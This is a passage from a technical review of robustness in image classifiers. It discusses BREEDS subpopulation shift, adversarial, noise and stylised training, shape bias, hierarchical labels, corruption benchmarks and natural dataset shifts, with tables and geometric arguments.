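| | Stylised | 79.21 | 43.96 ± 2.38 | 55.5 | 80.94 | 44.16 ± 2.43 | 54.6 |
| Non-living-26 | Standard | 88.09 | 41.87 ± 2.01 | 47.5 | 89.64 | 43.03 ± 1.99 | 48.0 |
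| | Erasing | 88.68 | 43.17 ± 2.10 | 48.7 | 89.62 | 43.53 ± 1.89 | 48.6 |
| | Noise | 78.14 | 35.13 ± 1.94 | 45.0 | 79.26 | 34.89 ± 1.91 | 44.0 |
| | Stylised | 71.43 | 30.56 ± 1.75 | 42.8 | 71.49 | 31.10 ± 1.80 | 43.5 |

Erasing patches raised target accuracy in six of the eight comparisons with standard training and left source accuracy almost unchanged. The average gain in target accuracy over all eight was about 0.6 points. None of the effects on source, target or relative accuracy exceeds the combined margin of error, so the results are compatible with either a small benefit or none. On Entity-13, target accuracy rose by 1.27 points for ResNet-18, with a combined margin of ±1.77, but fell by 0.74 points for ResNet-34.

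Even so, erasing looks better than adversarial training. On every task, ResNet-18's target accuracy was 1.1 to 3.8 points higher with erasing than with adversarial training at the smaller budget, although only the difference on Living-17 exceeds its combined margin. Erasing also avoided the usual loss of source accuracy.

Training with noise or stylised images did much worse. Noise lowered source accuracy by 9 to 14 points and target accuracy by 7 to 14. Stylised images lowered source accuracy by 12 to 18 points and target accuracy by 11 to 16. All of these losses are far outside the intervals. Relative accuracy also fell every time, by 2.6 to 8.6 points with noise and 2.4 to 9.8 with stylised images.

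Some of the fall in relative accuracy may be associated with the lower source accuracy, as it is among standard networks, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate how much. The three standard ResNets have source accuracies between 87% and 93%, too high to predict how a standard network at 75% would perform.

### Does texture help with unseen subpopulations?

Santurkar and colleagues take the poor results of stylised training as a sign that texture may matter on these tasks, especially for unseen subpopulations. This seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, who argued that networks relying more on shape are more robust.

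Geirhos and colleagues measured reliance on shape with images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers naming the shape among those naming either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50, but 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. That network was also more accurate than the standard one under noise, changes of contrast and every other distortion they tried except blurring.

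The two findings concern different shifts. A distortion damages the texture of a familiar object and leaves much of its outline, so shape is the safer clue. An unseen breed may have an unfamiliar outline and a familiar coat. In Living-17, networks learn "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and then meet the papillon, which has large fringed ears and a narrow muzzle. (Fur alone is no answer either, since the same task includes wolves, foxes, bears and cats.)

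The results by task give the texture explanation some support. Stylised training reduced relative accuracy most on Living-17, where animals in the same category often share fur, scales or feathers. Adversarial training, which also shifts networks towards relying on shape, had its worst results there too. Noise, however, reduced relative accuracy most on Entity-30.

Another explanation for the losses is that the stylised networks were trained on painted images and tested on photographs, so even the source test involved a large change. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images reached 60.18% on ordinary ImageNet, against 76.13% for standard training. Training on stylised and ordinary images together removed most of this loss, raising accuracy to 74.59%, and further training on ordinary images raised it to 76.72%.

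BREEDS has no results for training on both stylised images and photographs, so it cannot separate the effect of losing texture from the effect of unfamiliarity with photographs. The stylised networks were still less accurate than the standard ones after Santurkar and colleagues refitted the last layer on target photographs, which suggests that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the gap. But refitting leaves all the earlier layers unchanged from stylised training. Training on both kinds of image and then testing on unseen subpopulations would be a fairer test of shape bias.

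Later work gives little reason to expect shape bias to help in general. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The table shows five of them. The attack changes each pixel value by at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the sketches are drawings of ImageNet objects.

| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on sketches |
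|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.15 | 18.39 | 24.09 |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.18 | 12.33 | 30.09 |
| Noise | 0.51 | 67.22 | 48.27 | 19.99 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 0.5 | 0.41 | 73.17 | 64.30 | 24.21 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 1 | 0.48 | 70.42 | 64.37 | 23.68 |

Training on stylised images improved accuracy on sketches, which lack the textures of photographs, but made the network more vulnerable to attack. The noise-trained network and the adversarially trained one with a budget of 1 have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracies under attack differ by 16 points. A network's shape bias is therefore a poor predictor of which changes it will withstand.

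Across all 48 models, Gavrikov and Keuper found that ordinary accuracy fell as shape bias rose. Among the adversarially trained models, accuracy on sketches and other artistic renderings peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the other models, shape bias was moderately linked to accuracy on such renderings, but not consistently linked to accuracy on the rest of the tests. The study used one architecture and did not hold out subpopulations, so it provides only indirect evidence about new breeds.

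*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in models trained on altered images. As shape bias rose, robustness to style changes usually improved and robustness to noise declined. Geirhos and colleagues instead reported a gain under noise, so even for corruptions the benefit of shape bias seems to depend on how a network acquired it.

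### Would better-tuned noise match adversarial training?

Santurkar and colleagues expected that Gaussian noise at a better-chosen level could perform about as well as l2 adversarial training, citing work by Nic Ford and colleagues that connects adversarial examples with errors in random noise. They tried only one noise level, so their experiment did not test this.

Simple geometry shows why the two might be related. Suppose that the boundary between "dog" and "not dog" is flat near some image and lies at a Euclidean distance d from it. Noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value also has standard deviation σ in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. The chance that it pushes the image across is therefore

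$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.2 and d = 0.5, this is about 0.6%. A network that labels more than 99.4% of the noisy copies correctly must then keep its boundary more than 0.5 away, so no adversarial change within the smaller BREEDS budget could fool it on that image. Real boundaries are curved, which makes this a rough guide at best.

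The same calculation may help explain why noise lowers accuracy so much. If an image's 150,528 values run from 0 to 1, noise of this strength has a total length of about 78. An adversarial change of length 0.5 is less than a hundredth as long, but it can test the same boundary because all of it points in a harmful direction.

The figures from Gavrikov and Keuper partly support the connection. Noise training raised accuracy under attack from 18.39% to 48.27%, but adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 protected more and left ordinary accuracy about 6 points higher. That comparison uses another group's noise recipe on full ImageNet and does not show what the best noise level would achieve. NoisyMix, which combines noise with other changes to the images, reached 77.05% on ordinary images and 50.70% under attack, so training with noise need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

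Matching adversarial training's accuracy on unseen subpopulations would be a modest achievement for training with noise. Weaker noise would bring target accuracy closer to the standard network's, as a smaller adversarial budget would, and for ResNet-18 on Entity-13 that alone would almost certainly be enough to match adversarial training. A more useful experiment would look for a noise level that beats standard training.

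### Training on the category hierarchy

Unlike these defences, the method in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) was designed for new subpopulations. It teaches the network broader categories as well as the ones it has to recognise, so a photograph of a bloodhound is labelled "mammal", "carnivore" and "dog". The hope is that features learnt from many carnivores will still apply to an unfamiliar dog.

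Their network is a ResNet-18 with a separate output layer, or head, for each level of the hierarchy. In the example with three levels, the head for the broadest category sits after the third block of layers and the other two after the fourth. The loss at level l is

$$L_l = \text{CE}\big(F_l(x), y_l\big)\cdot V_l,$$

where F_l(x) is the output of that head, y_l is the correct label at that level, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. V_l is 1 if all the earlier heads labelled the image correctly and 0 otherwise. If the network mistakes the bloodhound for a reptile, the image trains only the first head and the layers below it. The finer heads thus learn to make distinctions within broader categories that the network already gets right.

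Mukherjee and colleagues compared this with an ordinary ResNet-18 that they trained themselves:

| Task | Ordinary source | Ordinary target | Hierarchical source | Hierarchical target | Change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 92.30 | 57.02 | 93.17 | 60.53 | +3.51 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.30 | 42.06 | 87.41 | 42.93 | +0.87 |
| Entity-30 | 88.00 | 49.62 | 87.95 | 50.32 | +0.70 |

The reported gain on Living-17 is about 3.5% over the ordinary network and about 1.7% over Branch-CNN, an existing method that also trains several heads on the hierarchy but adds up their losses without the condition V. Branch-CNN reached 58.80%. About half of the improvement over the ordinary network therefore came from the hierarchical labels and the extra heads, and the other half from the conditional training.

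Mukherjee and colleagues replaced most of the unseen animals in Living-17 with others to make two further versions of the test, and still found gains of 3.1 and 2.6 points. On Non-living-26, which has a deeper hierarchy, fewer images passed all the earlier heads to reach the last one, and source accuracy fell. Merging the top two levels recovered some source accuracy but lowered target accuracy to 42.40%.

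Mistakes on Living-17 also became less serious. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the average number of steps in the hierarchy between the predicted and the correct category, counting correct answers as zero. This average fell by about 11%, mostly because the error rate fell by about 8%.

These gains are not strictly comparable with those in BREEDS because the baselines differ. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 57.02% on Living-17 in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests and 58.21% in Santurkar and colleagues'. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain on Living-17 is 2.3 points instead of 3.5. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged five runs on Living-17 and three on the other tasks, which reduces the effect of a lucky run, but they gave no confidence intervals. By the usual formula for a test of this size, the 3.5-point gain on Living-17 just exceeds the combined margin of ±3.3 points, and the gains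 on the other two tasks are well within their margins.

The hierarchical network also trained on labels for broader categories, which the other networks lacked. Random erasing needs no extra labels, and in a single run it brought ResNet-18 to 59.60% accuracy on Living-17, within one percentage point of the hierarchical network.

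## Why adversarial training helps more against image corruptions

Santurkar and colleagues contrast their small gains on unseen subpopulations with the much larger gains that adversarial training can bring on corrupted images. The contrast is sharp for small images such as those in CIFAR-10. But for ImageNet images, which BREEDS uses, a careful comparison found a gain of only about one point on corrupted images, so there may be less to explain than the contrast suggests.

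### Gains and losses on corrupted images

The two usual corruption benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness and contrast, along with elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Early studies disagreed on whether adversarial training helps against image corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the perturbation budget used in training. Earlier studies had mostly tested published networks, which were trained with budgets suited to defence against attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with a range of budgets and kept the one that did best on corrupted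 images. In the table, relative accuracy is accuracy on corrupted images divided by ordinary accuracy, and ImageNet-100 contains every tenth class of ImageNet.

| Images | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| | Adversarial (l2) | 93.6 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Standard | 86.6 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
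| | Adversarial (l2) | 86.3 | 48.4 | 56.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.9 on ImageNet-100. Relative accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose by 1.2 points, compared with a best gain of 1.9 points and an average loss of 0.2 in BREEDS.

Tuning may account for part of that remaining difference. The best l2 budget on ImageNet-100 was 0.05 or 0.1, and even the smaller BREEDS budget was at least five times as large if the pixel scales match. Nobody knows how a network trained with a budget of 0.1 would do on the BREEDS tasks.

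ImageNet-C's file format may also hide some of the benefit. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested an ImageNet network trained with added noise. This network was 27 points more accurate than a standard one when Gaussian noise was applied directly to the test images, but only 4 points more accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs. Kireev and colleagues used the published files. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its files are uncompressed.

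The average also conceals large differences between corruptions. The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at three of the budgets that Kireev and colleagues tried, including the two values used in BREEDS. (The same ε is a stricter limit per pixel on a large image than on a small one.)

| Corruption | Standard | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 kinds) | 52.9 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 77.7 |
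| Blur (4 kinds) | 74.8 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 77.1 |
| JPEG, pixelation, elastic distortion | 80.1 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 79.9 |
| Snow, frost | 81.7 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 73.3 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

About two-thirds of the average gain at the best budget comes from the noise corruptions. On the other twelve corruptions, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.8%. Adversarial training would therefore have looked much less useful on a benchmark with fewer kinds of noise.

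Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast at every perturbation budget. At the smallest, ε = 0.01, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 86.7% on fog and from 76.4% to 72.3% on contrast. The best budget varied by corruption, from about 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones. At ε = 1, average accuracy was lower than with standard training.

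Ford and colleagues had already seen adversarial training reduce accuracy on fog and contrast changes in the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published, which was trained with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. This network averaged 80.9% accuracy over the benchmark, against 76.3% for a standard network. But its accuracy was lower than the standard network's on the most severe contrast change (55.3% against 85.7%) and the most severe fog (44.2% against 76.6%).

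Whether an adversarially trained network counts as more robust to corruptions depends on how one averages its errors. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that an adversarially trained network had an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 77% for their own standard network. They also calculated the mean corruption error, which divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error and then averages the ratios. By that measure the adversarially trained network was 8% worse. Its error on brightness was 13%, compared with the standard network's 5%, and this ratio of 2.6 outweighed much larger reductions in percentage points on noise.

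### Why noise is a favourable case

The largest gains have a simple geometric explanation. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes an image across a flat boundary at distance d with probability Φ(−d/σ), the formula used earlier to compare noise with adversarial training. If σ = 0.1 and adversarial training widens d from 0.1 to 0.2, the error falls from about 16% to about 2%. This small widening helps even though the whole noise vector in a 224 by 224 colour image is about 39 long, nearly 200 times the wider distance, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. The noise typically moves the image only 0.1 in the direction that leads straight across.

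The measured size of the corruptions is consistent with this explanation. Kireev and colleagues found that Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C changes an image by an average l2 distance of 2.19 at the mildest level and 5.34 at the most severe, or 22 and 53 times the best training budget of 0.1. But spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, these distances amount to a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.10 per value. The noise therefore typically moves an image no further than the budget in any direction fixed in advance.

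Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33 times the noise's standard deviation away from the image. For most images, the measured distance was close to this prediction in standard, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

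They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the bound is 0.23. So if at least half of the noisy copies are farther than 0.23 from the nearest input the network mislabels, the network must mislabel fewer than 1% of all the copies. Protecting a network against small attacks on noisy images must therefore also improve its accuracy under noise. No comparable theorem links protection against small attacks to accuracy on unseen breeds.

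Adversarial training can reduce accuracy even under noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning a shortcut, thresholding its input, which defeats small changes to each pixel but produces a decision boundary that is far from flat. Their theorem does not rule this out, because a network can resist attacks on clean digits without resisting them on noisy ones.

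If the benefit comes from keeping the boundary away from the image, well-designed noise training should provide it too. Kireev and colleagues found that the usual practice of adding noise to every training image can make a network fit one noise level too closely. Its loss was lowest near that level and higher with less noise or none. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. The test includes noise, which gives this network some unfair advantage, but on the twelve other corruptions it and the adversarially trained network averaged almost the same accuracy, 83.9% and 83.8%. On ImageNet-100 the same change raised accuracy on corrupted images from 46.7% to 55.2%, though accuracy on uncorrupted images was 2.8 points below that of standard training. Noise training did badly on the BREEDS tasks, so it would be sensible to retry it there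 with unaltered images mixed in.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

The flat-boundary calculation cannot explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. To explain this, Yin and colleagues looked at spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies represent fine detail. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency content relative to a natural photograph, and blur removes it. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

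Yin and colleagues measured networks' errors on CIFAR-10 images after adding wave patterns of different frequencies, one at a time. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When the researchers instead added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained network.

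The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from a network trained without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues trained it with a filter that removes high frequencies from its input images. Compared with a standard network, its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, which cameras produce in dim light. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Discouraging a network from using fine detail is therefore enough to produce much the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training.

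This explanation fails for fog, which is mostly a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues added random noise with the same frequencies as fog to the training images, expecting accuracy on fog to improve. Average accuracy instead fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, although the network had become less sensitive to low-frequency patterns. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies.

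In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network responds to depend on the dataset, the architecture and the training method, so the CIFAR-10 results may not apply to BREEDS.

The frequency account doesn't clearly predict whether adversarial training helps on unseen breeds. A new breed can differ from familiar ones in its coat, which is mostly fine detail, and in its build, which is mostly a broad pattern. Relying less on fine detail would help if the coat is misleading, but it would hurt if the coat is what the new breed shares with the familiar ones.

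### Extending the geometry to unseen breeds

The geometric explanation for the smaller gains on unseen subpopulations rests on three premises:

1. Adversarial training protects a ball of radius ε around each training image, which contains only slight variants of that image.
2. Corruptions resemble those variants in the directions that matter to the classifier, even if the total change is much longer than ε.
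3. Unseen breeds do not. They differ from the training images by much more than ε in those directions.

BREEDS did not test this explanation. Santurkar and colleagues compared accuracies but did not measure how far the new subpopulations move images towards a decision boundary.

If a change of breed moved photographs 3 units straight towards a flat boundary, one that started 0.1 units away would end up 2.9 units beyond it, and one that started 0.2 units away would end up 2.8 units beyond it. The network would mislabel both, so the extra 0.1 units of distance would not help.

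More realistically, some photographs would move towards the boundary and others away from it. If the positions of the new photographs relative to the boundary follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, widening the distance by w changes the label of at most

$$\frac{w}{s\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\frac{w}{s}$$

of them. With s = 3 and w = 0.1, this is 1.3% of the photographs, wherever the centre of the distribution lies. With w = 0.5, the smaller BREEDS budget, it is almost 7%. Small gains therefore do not follow from the geometry alone. They require either a spread well above 3 or an offsetting loss from other effects of the training, and the value of 3 is only an assumption.

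The premise about the ball is true by construction, to the extent that training succeeds. The measured distances support the premise about corruptions well for Gaussian noise, but there is less support for other kinds. A blur or a change of brightness has a definite direction, so it may not be almost entirely parallel to the boundary.

The distances that Kireev and colleagues measured for other corruptions confirm that distance is a poor guide to how adversarial training affects accuracy. The average change ranged from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the most severe brightness change, so every corruption lies outside the training ball of radius 0.1. Fog reached 10.20, which is close to the figure for brightness, but standard training handled brightness well, and adversarial training reduced accuracy far more on fog than on brightness.

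These studies do not directly test the premise about unseen breeds, since none reports l2 distances between photographs of different breeds. As a rough estimate, if the pixel values of two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.25, the photographs are about 97 apart at 224 by 224 pixels and about 14 apart at the size of CIFAR-10 images. The second figure is close to the distance for severe brightness corruption, which networks mostly withstand.

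Two photographs of different poodles would also be far apart by this estimate, yet networks still label about 90% of new photographs of familiar breeds correctly. Distance from the training images therefore cannot explain why unseen breeds are difficult. The explanation must involve a difference in the direction of the change, which pixel distances do not measure.

The idea of moving several units towards the boundary has another problem, because mislabelled photographs may lie much closer to it than that. Ford and colleagues found an error only 0.024 away from one ImageNet photograph. If the boundary passes equally close to photographs that a standard network gets wrong, a mislabelled Dalmatian may need only a tiny alteration to be labelled "dog". Boundaries that come so close to most images must fold through the space of images, so a single flat surface does not describe them.

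Researchers could check this by running an attack in reverse. For each mislabelled photograph of an unseen breed, they would search for the smallest alteration that produces the correct label. If most of these alterations were much larger than ε, that would support the premise about breeds. The test would work better on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones, because a tiny alteration can make a standard network produce almost any label.

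One recent finding fits the idea that the protection is narrow. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe poor transfer of robustness between l-infinity and l2 attacks as one of two major limitations of adversarial training, alongside the loss of ordinary accuracy. If protection transfers poorly from one kind of small alteration to another, we can't assume it extends to new breeds. But the comparison is only suggestive, because attacks search for the worst change, unlike fog or a new breed such as the Dalmatian.

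### The same idea for whole datasets

Distributionally robust optimisation uses a set of distributions around the training distribution P, much as adversarial training uses a ball around each image. It minimises the loss under the worst distribution Q in that set. The set therefore determines which changes in distribution the model is trained to handle.

The set that corresponds to adversarial training uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞. To calculate it, one pairs the examples of P with those of Q, notes the longest distance within any pair, and chooses the pairing that makes this longest distance as small as possible. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so that no pairing can turn a dog into a cat. With l2 distance between images, the training problem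 becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Each image can move by up to ε independently of the others, so moving each one to its own worst position gives the worst Q. This is ordinary adversarial training, which guards against every distribution reachable by moving each training image by at most ε without changing its label.

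A set of this kind can include images that never occurred in training, which reweighting the existing photographs cannot add. But it would include the distribution of unseen breeds only if each new photograph could be paired with an old one that has the same label and lies within ε of it. With ε = 0.5, the new photographs would have to be near-copies of the old ones.

Bai and colleagues replace W∞ with W₂, which limits the root mean square of the distances the images move instead of the longest distance. Some images can then move farther if others don't move, so if only 1% of them move, each can move ten times the budget. They tested this against attacks on CIFAR-10, not on new kinds of object. It would not bring unseen breeds within the budget, because every test photograph in BREEDS shows a new subpopulation and so all of them would have to move.

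The guarantee therefore covers neither unseen breeds nor the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. With a training budget of 0.1, those corruptions are on average between 4 and 130 times too far away to be covered, yet accuracy on most of them still improved. This lack of coverage cannot by itself explain why adversarial training helps with corruptions but not with unseen breeds.

### Changed features and what the geometry leaves out

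The main objection to the geometric account is that adversarial training changes which patterns a network uses, as well as moving a boundary away from the training images. The new patterns may carry over better or worse to unseen breeds, for instance if the network comes to rely more on the background, and the size of ε is little help in predicting which will happen.

Standard networks can use patterns that people would not. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet images that kept only their high frequencies and looked almost blank to a person, and still obtained over 50% accuracy. Adversarial training discourages the use of such detail. On CIFAR-10, the alterations that fool a standard network have a large share of high frequencies, while those that fool an adversarially trained network have frequencies much like those of natural images.

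The losses on fog and contrast support this objection. If training only moved the boundary farther from each image, accuracy on fog might not improve, but it should not fall by 11 points. The results from the filtered network show that changing the detail a network can use can cause such losses. The same reasoning applies to Living-17, the BREEDS task with dog breeds, where adversarial training lowered accuracy on unseen subpopulations by more than it lowered source accuracy. If training only widened the margins, accuracy there should rise by a negligible amount. A loss of useful texture could explain the result, although BREEDS did not test that either.

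The geometry also does not explain the gains on several structured corruptions. JPEG compression moves CIFAR-10 images by an average of 1.6 to 2.4, depending on severity, and its changes are not random. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 still raised accuracy on compressed images from 79.3% to 90.2%. The frequency account explains this gain better, since compression mainly disturbs fine detail. Neither account explains why gains were much larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100, unless the file format is mostly responsible.

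Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on three other datasets without retuning them, which gives some indication of how far the benefit on corruptions extends. With l2 adversarial training, accuracy fell from 5.9% to 5.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers selected for being difficult. It stayed at 33.2% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and rose from 16.6% to 17.7% on stylised ImageNet. These networks had gained only 0.9 points on corruptions, so there was little benefit to carry over.

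*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tests 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained networks for robustness, treats the link between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural shifts as unsettled. It cites Taori and colleagues, who found only a weak correlation, and later work by Laugros and colleagues, who found a much stronger one when the test included a broad range of corruptions. Noise alone would be a particularly poor guide to accuracy on unseen breeds, because the geometry makes adversarial training most helpful against noise.

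An experiment could separate the effect of wider margins from that of changed features. Researchers could train one network with noise and another adversarially, tune both so that their nearest errors are equally far from the source images, and compare them on the BREEDS tasks. If the margins mattered rather than the features, both networks should lose about the same share of their accuracy on unseen breeds.

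## Robust models on natural changes of dataset

Tests on ordinary photographs from new sources are closer to the question of unseen subpopulations than corruption benchmarks are, because photographs of unseen breeds are also unaltered. However, few of these tests control which kinds of object appear. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models had some intervention meant to make them more robust. The adversarially trained models did better on neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy would suggest, and some also did on artworks, but they had almost no such advantage on ImageNetV2, the closest repeat of ImageNet.

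### The test sets and their trend lines

The other models were 78 standard ones and 30 that had learnt from much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. (The published group sizes add up to 194, which leaves ten models unexplained.) Most of the test conditions are corruptions or attacks. Seven use only unmodified images:

| Test set | What is new | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Fresh photographs, gathered by repeating ImageNet's own procedure | ImageNet test images |
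| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | ImageNet images of the 113 shared classes |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, anchor frames (two tests) | Single video frames in 30 and 24 broad categories | ImageNet images of the matching classes |
| The same two sets, neighbouring frames (two tests) | Up to 20 similar frames around each anchor frame | The anchor frames |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled | ImageNet images of the same 200 classes |

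Taori and colleagues fitted a separate trend line for each shift, using only the standard models. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under the shift almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and very well on ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid anchor frames (0.95 each). The fit was looser on the YTBB anchor frames (0.83), whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

For ImageNet-A, the line fitted to accuracy on the dataset against ordinary accuracy needs a bend at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, because the dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Above the bend, each additional percentage point of ordinary accuracy corresponds to a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Most of the adversarially trained networks fall below the bend, so this test reveals little about them.

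### Neighbouring video frames

A network gets credit for a group of neighbouring frames only if it labels every frame correctly. This resembles an attack limited to a few alterations, all produced by small movements of the camera or the object.

Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Yet the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they were less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. The two measures are linked by

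$$\tau(f') = \rho(f') - \rho(f) - \big[\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f'))\big],$$

where f is the standard network, f′ the adversarially trained one, and β the trend. The bracket is the distance that the network slides down the trend line because adversarial training made it less accurate on the anchor frames.

For the ResNet-50 versions alone, effective robustness averaged 4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on YTBB-Robust. If the standard ResNet-50 lies on the trend, the trend implies that the lower standard accuracy caused by adversarial training should have reduced accuracy by about 12.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (4.3 + 8.5) and 4.6 on YTBB-Robust (3.9 + 0.7). Adversarial training offset a third of this expected loss on the first set and most of it on the second.

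These networks lose a lot of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images partly because they were trained with large perturbation budgets. One, with an l2 budget of 3, three times the larger BREEDS budget, reached 57.9%, against 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Two others, with l-infinity budgets of 4 and 8 on the 0–255 scale, reached 62.4% and 47.9%. A smaller budget would reduce this loss, but it might also reduce the effective robustness.

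### Newly collected photographs and artworks

On ImageNetV2, the adversarially trained networks range from about 0.5 points below the trend to 1.4 points above it. The one furthest above the trend has only 47.9% ordinary accuracy, which makes it a poor choice for labelling new photographs. Of the ResNet-50 versions, only some of those trained on more data were consistently positive on both measures across the four newly collected sets.

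On the YTBB anchor frames, ResNet-50s trained with l2 and l-infinity attacks each had an effective robustness of 6.4 points, but adversarial training usually still lowered accuracy. Training on JPEG-compressed images did better on accuracy, with a relative robustness of 6.3 points and an effective robustness of 5.4. On ImageNetV2, however, the same network was 0.2 points below the trend.

The clearest success came on the artworks in ImageNet-R, where one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and gained 5.7 points of accuracy. This network also has extra layers that remove noise from its internal features, so adversarial training may not explain all of the improvement. Two related networks also did well on both measures when tested on ImageNet-R and on a set of sketches.

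In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached the more hopeful conclusion that larger models and artificial changes to the training images can improve accuracy on real shifts. Some methods consistently helped when texture or local image statistics changed, but not when the photographs came from other places. Taori and colleagues' results for DeepAugment, a method from the same paper, fit this pattern. It had an effective robustness of about 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R when combined with another augmentation method, and none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A new breed differs in more than texture, so the gains on ImageNet-R's artworks are only a partial reason for optimism.

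### Synthetic tests as predictors

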